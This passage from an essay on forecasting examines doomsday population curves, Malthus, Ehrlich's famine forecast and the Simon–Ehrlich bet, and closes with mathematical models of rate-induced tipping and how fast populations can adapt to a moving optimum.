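They acknowledged that the data fix the date only loosely. A computer search for the best curve found many that fitted about equally well. They then tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date, and the acceleration showed up with all three. A simple fit with the date left free gave 2078. To narrow the range, they added waves to the curve, and they cited similar dates from world output and share prices as support. But adding waves improves almost any fit, so this is weak support. *End of the world in 2026?*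 found that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if *k* is 1.17.

This explains what was wrong with the original margin of 5.5 years. It measured only how much the scatter in the data could move the date if the formula was right, and left out the much larger risk that the formula was wrong. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues add that a fit made far from the date when a curve shoots up must give large errors, even when the curve seems to describe the data accurately.

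Yakovenko examined a much longer record, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found that the hyperbola fits only a small part of it. Population at first grew exponentially and very slowly, taking some 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then sped up gradually. Around 1700 it became much faster, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He finds the hyperbola only after this change, and it reaches infinity in 2030. The data stop fitting it after 2000, so the formula is supported by about three hundred years of data instead of two thousand.

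The original formula's results for the early centuries support him. It gives 95 million people for the year 0 and 445 million for 1600, nearly a fivefold rise. The estimates that Johansen and Sornette cite only double over that period, from about 300 million to 600 million. A curve can pass close to the recent points on a graph and be badly wrong about the distant ones, in which case only the recent points support it.

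Yakovenko's date of 2000 for the end of hyperbolic growth looks too late. The curve he fitted gives about 8.5 billion people for that year, but there were just over 6 billion, so growth must have fallen below the curve well before then, as the growth rates suggest. His forecast may also be wrong. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's count has already passed that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, and the UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His curve also assumes that population will fall as quickly as it rose, and it is hard to see why it should. For that to happen, births would have to drop far below deaths within a generation.

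### Henry Adams and the end of thought in 1921

The population formula started from counts of people. Some forecasts of this kind start instead from a list of historical periods, so the forecaster supplies the data as well as the curve. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, the American historian Henry Adams held that human thought passes through phases, and he supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase had lasted the 300 years from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase would last about four more and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

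Adams saw that the result depended on where he set the boundaries between phases. He noted that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025, a difference he treated as small.

A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, the square root is 60, and so the electric phase ended in 1905, four years before Adams wrote. In centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, the square root is 1.73, and so the electric phase runs until 2073. Even in years, the series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped calculating there. The next phases would last two years, then 1.4, then 1.2, always a little more than one, so there would be no last phase.

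Milestones in a list compiled by hand tend to crowd together towards the present whether or not change sped up, because people remember more of the recent past and divide it more finely. A fair test is to have someone else compile the list without knowing what it is for. Another is to change the unit or merge two neighbouring periods and check whether the predicted date stays about the same.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

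Critics of an alarming curve often reply that it will turn out to be logistic, with growth slowing as it nears a limit. They may well be right, but they usually can't show it from the data either.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

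At year 6 the lowest curve is 6% below the highest, and six years later it is 80% below. Early on, a logistic curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is below the exponential by about that same percentage. The population estimates of 1960 missed the fitted curve by 7% on average. With errors that large, you could not detect a ceiling sixteen times the present level, because it would lower the curve by only about 6%.

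Calculating the ceiling from early data doesn't help much. Suppose someone measures the last column at years 0, 3 and 6. Three perfect counts give the right ceiling of 1,000. If the third count is 3% too low, the calculated ceiling is about 600, and if it is 3% too high, about 2,700. If it is 5% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling.

In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and calculated that the population would level off at about 197 million. The curve predicted the population well until 1950, but the country passed 197 million in the late 1960s and now has over 330 million people. A claim that a trend will level off is also a forecast, and the forecaster needs a reason for putting the ceiling at a particular level.

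A falling growth rate is the best early sign that a ceiling exists, and you can see it without fitting a curve. In the last column, the yearly increase falls from close to 100% at the start to 94% in year 6 and 80% in year 8. But each growth rate is calculated from two counts, so it contains the errors of both, and one slow year means little. World population growth dipped around 1960 because of famine in China, just before the fastest decade of growth on record.

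### What a careful reader could have known in 1960

All the evidence against the formula so far came after 1960. A reader of *Science* in November 1960 would have found 1/*N* falling at least as steeply as the formula required, and the growth rate rising.

A further check is to fit the curve without the most recent data and see how well it predicts them. The authors claimed something close to this when they said that Charlemagne, using the figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This was a reasonable check, and the formula seemed to pass. But holding data back only tests whether a curve has worked under past conditions. It would have shown the weakness in Adams's rule, which had no earlier success, but it could not have revealed a coming change in how many children people want.

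The authors also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. That is about right in years. But in doublings, the unit their formula uses, they were extrapolating from about five in the record to infinitely many in the remaining 68 years.

In 1960, a reader could have checked the formula with almost no data by asking what keeps the acceleration going and whether there can be enough of it. World population can't grow faster than the birth rate. There were then about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody ever died, the population could grow by only 3.5% a year. The formula requires that rate in 1998. If every country had raised its birth rate to about 50 per 1,000, as high as in the countries with the largest families, the limit would have been 5%. The formula requires 5% growth in 2007, so it had to fail by then, nineteen years before doomsday.

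The same question exposes the weak point in the argument about cooperation. That argument assumes a loop in which more people produce more knowledge, knowledge prevents deaths, and fewer deaths mean more people. Growth keeps accelerating only if every link keeps working. The link from knowledge to deaths was bound to weaken, because once most children survive, there are few early deaths left to prevent. Knowledge also turned out to include contraception and the schooling of girls, which reduce births. Anyone who says that a process will speed itself up, as some now say of AI research, needs to explain how each link in the loop works and what might exhaust it.

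The limit on births rules out an infinite population, but it doesn't rule out a very large one. For 2007, when the formula had to fail, it gives 9.3 billion people, three times as many as in 1960. Nothing a reader could check in 1960 ruled out a number like that, and the world's population has since come within a billion of it. Whether the world could cope with that many people depended on how fast farming and other absorbers could grow.

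## Measure how fast the absorber itself can grow

Malthus has a reputation for overlooking that farming could improve. He expected it to improve, and he put a number on how fast.

Malthus took Britain's population to be about 7 million and supposed that, unchecked, it would double every 25 years, as the population of the United States had been doing. He assumed that British farms would increase their output every 25 years by the amount they produced at the start, which he thought was the most generous assumption anyone could defend.

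| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the farms could feed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus calculated that after a century, 77 million people in Britain would have nothing to eat. He did the same calculation for the whole world, where emigration couldn't relieve the shortage, and found that after 225 years the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10.

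By 2023, when those 225 years ended, the world's population had grown about eightfold, from just under 1 billion when Malthus wrote to about 8.1 billion. If food had grown only by his equal steps, it would have grown tenfold, and people could have eaten slightly better than in 1798. So his estimate of the absorber was good enough, but the population did not double every 25 years.

### The catastrophe Malthus did not forecast

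Malthus worked out what would follow if nothing checked population in order to argue that something always does. The French philosopher Condorcet had supposed that population might outgrow the food supply in the very distant future. Malthus replied that the time "has long since arrived". People married late because they could not afford a family, and poverty and disease killed many of the children who were born. Famine came only when these other checks had not done enough.

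In Malthus's argument, food is an absorber that limits how fast population can grow. Population can't grow far beyond the food supply, because people who cannot eat do not survive to have children. Many later readers have taken the widening gap between population and food in his figures for a prediction of disaster. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026), for example, describes the 1798 essay as a warning that population would inevitably outstrip food.

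A prediction of disaster needs a date, but a claim that population pressure is constant can be checked against history. If the claim is true, better farming in the past should have produced more people without making them richer.

### Where his model fits

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, looked for that mark. Their version of the model has three steps.

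1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less. Output per worker is *y* = (*AX*/*L*)^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *X* is land, *L* is the number of workers and α lies between 0 and 1.
2. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ. Each adult therefore raises *n* = γ*y*/ρ children.
3. The next generation has *nL* workers. Population holds steady only when *n* = 1, which means when *y* = ρ/γ.

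Technology and land don't appear in that last expression, so they don't affect income in the long run. They do affect population size, since the steady population is proportional to *AX*.

Suppose α is one half and technology suddenly doubles. Income per worker rises by 41%. The next generation is 41% larger, and its income per worker is only 19% above the old level. After four generations, the population is 92% larger than it was at the start, and income per worker is only 2% above the old level.

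To test this, Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that population had not caused. They used the time since people in each country took up farming, which depended partly on the wild plants and animals that happened to live nearby. In 1500, countries with a 1% longer history of farming had about 1.1% more people per square kilometre, and countries with 1% better land had about 0.6% more. The effects on income were roughly a tenth as large, and too small to distinguish from zero. The finding about density is firmer because estimates of income in 1500 are rough and exist for far fewer countries.

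Historians object mainly to how fast people assume the model works. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, argues that farming societies grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached their ceiling. A gain could therefore last for centuries, long enough to matter to anyone living under a particular empire. He adds that people with the same amount of grain can still live better if they have clean water from an aqueduct or plentiful pottery. In the model, a 41% rise in income produces 41% more children straight away, but few real populations have responded so strongly. The average across fifteen centuries can look Malthusian even if most people never lived at the limit.

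Famine also limited population growth less than people often suppose, and the main limits were everyday malnutrition and disease. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who points out that death rates in ordinary years were so high that a population could not have sustained itself if famines had also been frequent.

The model assumes that extra income leads to more surviving children and that each extra worker on fixed land adds less output than the last. Both assumptions eventually failed, as yields rose fast enough to outweigh the shortage of land and richer parents began to have fewer children. Galor estimates that average world income rose fourteen-fold over the past two centuries as a result.

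### Boserup's reply

In Malthus's scheme, farming improves independently of population, and population adjusts to it. The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued the reverse in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965): a growing population makes farmers change how they farm.

Her main example was fallow land. A family that clears a patch of forest, crops it for two years and then leaves it for twenty has only about 9% of its land under crops at any time. It could plant eleven times as much by cropping every field every year, but the soil would then need weeding, manure and ploughing, so each meal would take more hours of work. Farmers who know how to do this may sensibly put it off until the old method can no longer feed them.

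If she was right, a forecaster can't find an absorber's limit by measuring what it handles today. Farmers with land to spare, for example, have no reason to grow as much as they could.

Evidence from the very long run gives her some support. Ashraf and Galor describe a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who combined her idea with Malthus's: more people bring better technology, which feeds more people. If so, the growth rate of world population should rise in proportion to its size, as in von Foerster's doomsday formula, and Kremer found that for most of history it had. This can't show whether population pressure drove the improvements, because larger populations also contain more people who might have a good idea.

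Boserup's mechanism also does not guarantee that the response comes in time. A village can shorten its fallow within a few seasons, but terraces and irrigation canals take years to build, and hungry people have little labour to spare for them.

### A famine with a date

In 1967 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *New Scientist* that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. He and his wife Anne repeated the forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and added that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

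This forecast is much better than Toffler's because it specifies the absorber, a countable sign of failure, and a date. It also rules out the excuse that somebody might act in time.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists every famine since 1870 that killed 100,000 people or more, and a few smaller ones. Those between 1970 and 1985 killed about 4.7 million people. The total rises to 6.5 million if it includes all deaths from the war famine in Biafra, Nigeria, which ended in 1970. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, the forecast was about thirty times too high.

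More than half of the 4.7 million died in Cambodia and Bangladesh, and neither case supports the argument that population outgrows food. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government starved its own people. In Bangladesh, food per person did not fall significantly in 1974, according to research that Our World in Data cites. Floods led traders and families to expect a shortage, and their panic buying raised the price of rice beyond what the poor could afford.

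The contrast is sharper over a longer period. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates about 130 million famine deaths in the century before 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Famines have become much smaller but not much rarer. About five began each decade before 1950, and about four have begun each decade since. Deaths have risen again in recent years, mainly because of wars in places such as Ethiopia and Sudan.

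Meanwhile the cereal harvest grew faster than the population. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world produced about 0.9 billion tonnes of cereals in 1961, 1.8 billion in 1985 and 3 billion in 2020. That is roughly 285, 375 and 385 kilograms per person. Nearly all of the increase came from higher yields, since the area used to grow cereals expanded by little more than a tenth.

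Yields have risen by a roughly constant 45 kilograms per hectare each year since 1961, so Malthus was right that harvests grow by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. As a percentage, the yearly gain has fallen from over 3% to about 1%. That would have been disastrous if population had kept growing at 2% a year, but population growth has slowed to less than 1%.

### What was visible in 1968

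The Ehrlichs began the book after a visit to Delhi in 1966, according to Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (*Nature*, 2026). They saw India at a very bad time. The monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the country relied partly on wheat shipped from the United States.

Plant breeders in Mexico, among them the American Norman Borlaug, had been working on wheat since the 1940s and already had a remedy. Their short, sturdy plants could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from a pre-drought record of about 12 million tonnes to more than 16 million in the spring of 1968, just as *The Population Bomb* came out, and to 20 million by 1970. New rice varieties from the Philippines spread through Asia in the same years. People soon called these changes the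 Green Revolution.

Ehrlich could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980. By that year India had about 165 million more people and had largely stopped importing grain.

The record Indian harvest came too late for the book, but the world's grain harvest had already risen from about 630 million tonnes in 1950 to about a billion in 1967. Grain production, the absorber, had grown by 2.7% a year over those seventeen years, while population, the load, had grown by a little under 2%. That alone would not have justified confidence that food supplies would keep up, since the extra grain was not necessarily growing where people were hungry, and a trend in the absorber needs the same scrutiny as a trend in the change. But it gave little support to the book's claim that the battle to feed humanity was over.

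The Green Revolution took about twenty-five years from the first breeding work to the first big Indian harvest in 1968, and nearly all of that time went into developing the seed. Once farmers could buy it, they raised the national wheat harvest to nearly two-thirds above its old record within four years. Anyone estimating how fast an absorber can respond needs to know whether the response is still being developed or is ready to be adopted.

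Kovarik reports that Borlaug, in his 1970 Nobel lecture, called the new crops a temporary reprieve and said that population control was still essential. Borlaug did not think he had refuted Ehrlich, and he was right that higher yields alone could not keep up with a population that kept doubling. The reprieve lasted because birth rates fell during it. Ehrlich later attributed the fall to women's education and jobs, the spread of contraception and the rising cost of a large family, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*.

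### Ehrlich's defence and his obituaries

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong in substance. In 2009 he called his book "way too optimistic" because he thought climate change and toxic pollution had made the human burden on the planet heavier than he had feared. Modern farming does contribute to these problems, but they concern other absorbers, such as the atmosphere, so they don't support a forecast about food with a deadline of 1985. Ordinary hunger does kill more people than famine, as his defenders could point out, but it was common long before 1968, so it doesn't show that a limit had just been crossed.

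Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford University, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*), and the assessments that followed disagreed sharply. Kovarik, a historian of the environment and the media, found his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, since other respected scientists had said similar things. Dorling judged that the emphasis on population had not proved justified. He credited the book with helping to spread contraception, but said it also encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. In December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a scientific journal for calling Ehrlich a "visionary" without mentioning his support for coercive sterilisation.

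Dorling also criticises the equation *I* = *PAT*, which Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren published in 1971. In it, environmental impact equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times a factor for technology. Dorling notes that affluence is total consumption divided by population, so population cancels out and impact depends only on total consumption and technology. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't make population irrelevant. If each person consumes the same as before, twice as many people consume twice as much. The equation does leave out how the three factors affect one another, such as Boserup's idea that a larger population may bring about better technology, or the tendency of richer people to have fewer children.

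### What the Simon–Ehrlich bet tested

The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity could overcome any shortage of materials, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it.

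All five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, which implies the basket had lost 58% of its value. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall at only 36%, perhaps because it uses a different set of prices. Simon won either way, and many people have since treated his win as proof that scarcity is not a problem.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested how the bet would have gone in other decades. They simulated buying the same basket at the start of every ten-year span from 1900–1910 to 1997–2007 and adjusted for consumer prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. The 1980–1990 span was among the fifteen worst for him. The version published in 2010 added a year of data and reached the same conclusion.

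Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and found that, excluding war years, Simon would have won 69.9% of the time. They also found that the basket's "time price", the hours a person must work to buy it, had fallen by 87.2% since 1900.

Both results can be right, because they concern different questions. Wars raise demand for metals, so someone studying whether population growth makes metals scarce has a reason to leave out the war years, although choosing what to exclude after seeing the data always invites suspicion. But an estimate of how often a real gambler would have won has to include those years, because gamblers can't control whether a war happens.

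The choice of measure matters as much, because wages have risen much faster than consumer prices. An hour's pay in America buys roughly seven or eight times as much as it did in 1900. A fall of 87.2% in the metals' time price (the hours of work needed to buy them) therefore means that they cost about the same, relative to other goods, as they did then.

Ehrlich's margin in the study by Kiel and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. A gain of 10.5% over ten years is about 1% a year. Averaging percentages overstates the gain when prices swing up and down. If a metal's price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it is back where it started, yet the average of +100% and −50% is a gain of 25%. The 98 spans overlap so heavily that they contain fewer than eleven separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite split the century into ten decades and found that Simon would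 have won five of them.

So a single ten-year bet on metals was close to a coin toss, and starting in 1980 improved Simon's odds. Prices were high that year after a decade of oil shocks and inflation. High prices encourage companies to open mines and look for substitutes, but many of these new supplies and substitutes arrive years later, when a recession may have cut demand. *Better lucky than good* (2022) examines what each man could have known in 1980 and concludes that Ehrlich, with a more careful choice of metals and amounts, should have won more often than not.

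The bet did not test *The Population Bomb*, which was about food, and Ehrlich would have preferred an environmental measure, according to Kovarik. It was not a very good test of metal supply either, because prices also depend on demand, cartels and speculation. Production figures are better evidence. The world's mines produced about half a million tonnes of copper in 1900 and about 20 million in 2019. An industry that can grow forty-fold without a lasting rise in the real price of its product is an absorber that responds to pressure, whichever side would win a bet on prices in a given decade.

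### Questions to ask about an absorber

An absorber's capacity may be fixed, it may be growing for reasons unrelated to the pressure on it, or it may grow in response to that pressure. The forecaster has to find out which of these is true, how long any response takes, and whether it has already begun.

Northern China's capacity to cope with drought once grew largely for reasons other than drought. A drought there in the 1870s led to a famine that killed at least 9 million people. A comparable drought in 1920–21 killed about half a million, and Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to better transport, which let relief reach the hungry. But an absorber's capacity can also shrink. When drought returned in 1928, civil war had wrecked the government's ability to help, and the World Peace Foundation estimates that about 10 million people died in that famine.

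Somebody also has to notice the pressure and have a reason to respond. High prices alert mining companies to a shortage and reward them for producing more. The economist Amartya Sen argued that elections and a free press play a similar role for governments, and that no working democracy had ever had a famine as a result. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. The famine killed about 30 million people, possibly more.

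A longer delay requires more spare capacity. If arrivals grow at an annual rate *g* and new capacity takes *T* years to appear, capacity must already be (1 + *g*)^*T* times current arrivals to avoid a backlog in the meantime.

| Growth of arrivals | Response takes 2 years | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 10% a year | 1.21 | 1.61 | 10.8 |
| Doubling every year | 4 | 32 | 34 million |

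World population never grew much faster than the rate in the first row, so farming could take a generation to develop a new kind of wheat, as long as it had some slack, imports or stored grain to draw on. If population had grown at 10% a year, the same programme would have arrived far too late. The history of food and metals is good evidence that absorbers can grow a great deal, but it comes almost entirely from changes slow enough to give them time to grow. It also comes from absorbers that people could enlarge by working or investing more, whereas some living things have a top speed that no amount of pressure will raise.

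## Ask whether speed itself can cause the failure

A change crosses a rate threshold when it happens faster than whatever has to absorb it can keep up. Suppose a small child is following a parent through a crowd. The child catches up wherever the parent stops, so no spot in the crowd is dangerous in itself. But if the parent keeps walking faster than the child can, the gap grows until the child loses sight of the parent and heads off somewhere else.

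The speed of a change can itself cause a system to fail, which mathematicians call rate-induced tipping. Changing conditions move the system's stable state too fast for the system to follow.

### The simplest model

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give an example that anyone can work through by hand. Let *x* be the state of some system and *L* an outside condition that affects it, such as temperature. The state changes according to

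d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *L*)² − *m*

where *m* is a positive constant.

Suppose first that *L* stays fixed. Then *x* stops changing where (*x* + *L*)² = *m*, at *x* = −*L* − √*m* and *x* = −*L* + √*m*. The lower point is stable, so *x* drifts back to it after a small push. The upper point is a brink. Once *x* passes it, *x* grows without limit, which represents failure. A different value of *L* shifts both points by the same amount and changes nothing else. The lower point is just as stable at *L* = 1,000 as at *L* = 0, so the model has no level threshold.

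Now let *L* rise at a constant speed *r*.

1. Define *y* = *x* + *L*, which is the system's position relative to the moving condition.
2. Because *L* grows by *r* per unit of time, d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *m* + *r*.
3. A resting point needs *y*² = *m* − *r*, and no real number satisfies that if *r* is greater than *m*.

The critical rate is therefore *m*. The system settles into following the moving stable point at a constant distance only when the rate is below *m*.

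The table shows the case *m* = 1 for a system that starts at the stable point. The gap is how far the system has fallen behind that point, and the brink is at a gap of 2.

| Time | Gap when *r* = 0.9 | Gap when *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.68 | no finite value |

At the lower speed, the gap levels off at 0.68. At the higher speed, it reaches the brink at time 8 and infinity just before time 9. Between times 2 and 6 it widens slowly, so someone watching then might expect it to stay manageable.

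The critical rate equals *m* because *m* is the fastest that this system can catch up. Like the child in the crowd, the system moves faster as it falls behind, but only up to a point. If *L* stops moving when the gap is 0.5, the system starts to close the gap at a speed of 0.75. This starting speed reaches its maximum of 1 at a gap of 1, then falls to 0.75 at a gap of 1.5 and to zero at the brink.

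A system that has already had a shock can therefore tolerate only slower change. Ashwin and his co-authors derive a formula that gives a critical rate of 0.75, instead of 1, for a system that starts with a gap of 1.5.

Wieczorek and colleagues point out that a change in conditions can look slow and still be too fast. Whether it is too fast depends on how quickly the stable state moves, and in some systems a small change in conditions moves that state a long way.

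Falling behind doesn't always lead to failure, though. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) describes a system whose target grows exponentially and which moves towards the target at a speed equal to the gap. If the target grows at a rate of 0.5, the system settles at two thirds of the target's value. The gap then doubles every 1.4 units of time, for ever, but the system doesn't fail. It has no top speed, because a bigger gap always makes it move faster. So showing that laws are falling further behind technology doesn't by itself show that anything will fail.

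Failure can also be gradual. *Hopf Bifurcations in Fast/Slow Systems with Rate-Dependent Tipping* (Hahn, 2017) describes systems that begin to swing around the moving state when the speed passes the critical rate. The swings are small at first and grow as the speed increases, so the point at which the system counts as tipped is partly a matter of choice.

### When the change stops or reverses

Few real changes continue at a constant speed for ever. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, studied changes that start at one level and end at another. They proved that a system follows its stable state to the end if the change is slow enough and the state stays stable throughout.

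A change that stops must also be large enough to do harm. In the simple model with *m* = 1, the system recovers from a sudden jump in *L* of less than 2, so no change that small can tip it at any speed. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) gives the general rule for systems with one variable: speed can cause tipping only if the old resting place lies outside the region from which the system would return to the new one.

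A larger change can exceed the steady limit for a while without tipping the system. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, used the same model with *m* = 1 and let *L* rise smoothly from 0 to 3 and then stop. With their figures, the system tips only if the peak speed reaches 3, three times the limit for a rise that never ends. At that peak speed, *L* rises faster than the steady limit for only a little over one unit of time. Ritchie and Sieber (2017), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, showed that the critical speed falls towards the steady limit as the rise becomes longer and gentler.

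Similarly, the licensing office can cope with applications that arrive all at once if they fit in the storage room, but if they keep arriving for years, the clerks must be able to process 100 a week. So it makes sense to compare a short burst of change with the buffer and a long trend with the absorption rate.

Slyman and Jones found that with added noise, the system could tip at rates of change well below the critical rate, and did so much more often than with noise alone. When random shocks are present, a safe speed therefore has to be some way below the critical rate.

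O'Keeffe and Wieczorek modelled a more realistic example, plants and the animals that graze on them. If the plants' growth rate rises gradually, the grazers multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises too quickly, the plants get ahead, and tall, dense growth is poorer food and hides predators. The grazers then eat and breed less, the plants grow taller still, and the grazers die out. With the growth rate starting at 0.75 a day, the grazers collapsed only if it rose past about 1.08 a day and, at its fastest, increased by more than about 0.045 each day.

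Reversing the change sometimes saved the grazers, but in other runs the collapse was already under way and the reversal made no difference. A rise and fall that ended before the animals had time to respond did no harm, so a temporary change can be dangerous only at intermediate speeds. In a more abstract model from the same paper, the reversal itself could cause the failure, because going back can also be too fast.

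### A population tracking a moving optimum

When an environment keeps changing, the traits that work best in it change too, and living things have to keep up. If warmer springs bring caterpillars out earlier each year, for example, the best date for a bird to lay its eggs also keeps getting earlier. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande worked out in 1993 how fast such an optimum can move before the population dies out, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the theory in 1995.

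The simple version uses four quantities. The optimum moves by *k* each generation. *G* is the genetic variance, the part of the variation between individuals that they pass on to their young. *V* is the width of selection, which is large if individuals far from the optimum do nearly as well as those close to it. The population grows at its maximum rate, *r*_max, when the average individual is at the optimum.

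1. Each generation, selection moves the population's average towards the optimum by *G*/*V* times the gap between them.
2. The gap stops growing when that movement equals *k*, which happens when the gap is *kV*/*G*.
3. A gap lowers the growth rate to *r*_max − gap²/(2*V*).
4. Growth is zero when the gap is √(2*r*_max*V*). Setting this equal to *kV*/*G* gives the critical rate, *k* = *G* × √(2*r*_max/*V*).

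*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* presents the gap in step 2 as a result from Lynch and Lande. *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* applies the rule in step 3 to each stage of an animal's life.

If *G* = 0.5, *V* = 20 and *r*_max = 0.5, with the trait measured in standard deviations, then *k* = 0.5 × √(1/20), or about 0.11 standard deviations per generation.

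| Movement of the optimum per generation | Steady gap | Population change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | +49% |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | +11% |
| 0.11 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | −33% |

These are growth rates for a population with room to expand. In the last row, a population that starts at the optimum starts to shrink only after more than fifty generations, because the gap takes that long to build up. Its average trait moves in the right direction throughout that time, so a biologist who measured only the trait might conclude that the species was adapting well.

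Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that such a population dies out because all its members, even the best adapted, are too far from the optimum to replace themselves. The cause is not a lack of genetic variation, which usually runs short only in the last stages of the collapse. A wider gap from the optimum would make evolution faster, but the population would soon die out.

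Weak selection can also be dangerous in the model. Raising *V* from 20 to 80, which weakens selection, halves the critical rate, because the population has to fall much further behind before selection moves it fast enough. In a fuller version of the model, very strong selection lowers the critical rate too, because it kills many individuals even when the population's average trait is right.

### How fast real populations can evolve

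Bürger and Lynch thought the usual limit was about 10% of a standard deviation per generation but might be as low as 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put it at 2 to 4%. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species, and moved the optimum at a different speed for each population. Half the populations went extinct within about 141 generations. Only 5% survived all 240,000 generations, and for these the optimum had typically moved 3% of a standard deviation per generation. The survivors also had unusually high mutation rates, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 1.9%.

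This is lower than the 0.11 in the worked example mainly because the example used generous inputs. The critical rate is proportional to *G*, so a population with *G* = 0.1 and everything else the same could keep up with a rate of only 0.022.

The limit matters most for animals that breed slowly. A population that shifts by 2 to 4% of a standard deviation per generation needs 25 to 50 generations to shift by a full one. That takes 50 to 100 years for great tits, whose generations last about two years, and 275 to 550 years for polar bears, whose generations last eleven.

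All these figures come from equations and simulations. The best test for a rate threshold keeps the total change the same and varies only the speed. Lindsey and co-workers did this in 2013 with *E. coli*, raising an antibiotic to the same final dose at different speeds. More populations died out when the dose rose quickly.

Breeders have pushed animals and plants well past the supposed limit. Pagel and his co-authors cite fruit flies that gained 13 to 19 standard deviations in bristle number over 75 to 90 generations, roughly 0.2 per generation. This doesn't refute the theory, because experimenters typically discard 80 to 95% of each generation and then restore the population to its full size, which nobody does for a wild species. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a drought in which 85% of a population of Darwin's finches died and average beak size rose by 0.66 standard deviations.

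Field records are harder to interpret. Pagel and his co-authors examined records of when 37 populations, nearly all of them birds, migrated or bred. The records covered a median of 29 years. In 25 of the populations, the timing was getting earlier, typically by 0.022 standard deviations a year. With generations of two to four years, that is 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations per generation, which is at or above the proposed limit. Laying dates in a sixty-year study of great tits shifted at a similar rate.

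But these birds may hardly be evolving. An individual bird can lay earlier in a warm spring without any genetic change, which biologists call plasticity, and the researchers who ran the great tit study think it can explain the whole trend. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) adds plasticity to Lynch and Lande's model. Suppose that each degree of warming makes the best laying date five days earlier, and that each bird shifts by four days through plasticity. Evolution then has to supply only the remaining day, so the climate can warm five times as fast as it could without plasticity before the population fails, provided that plasticity doesn't itself reduce the birds' survival or breeding.

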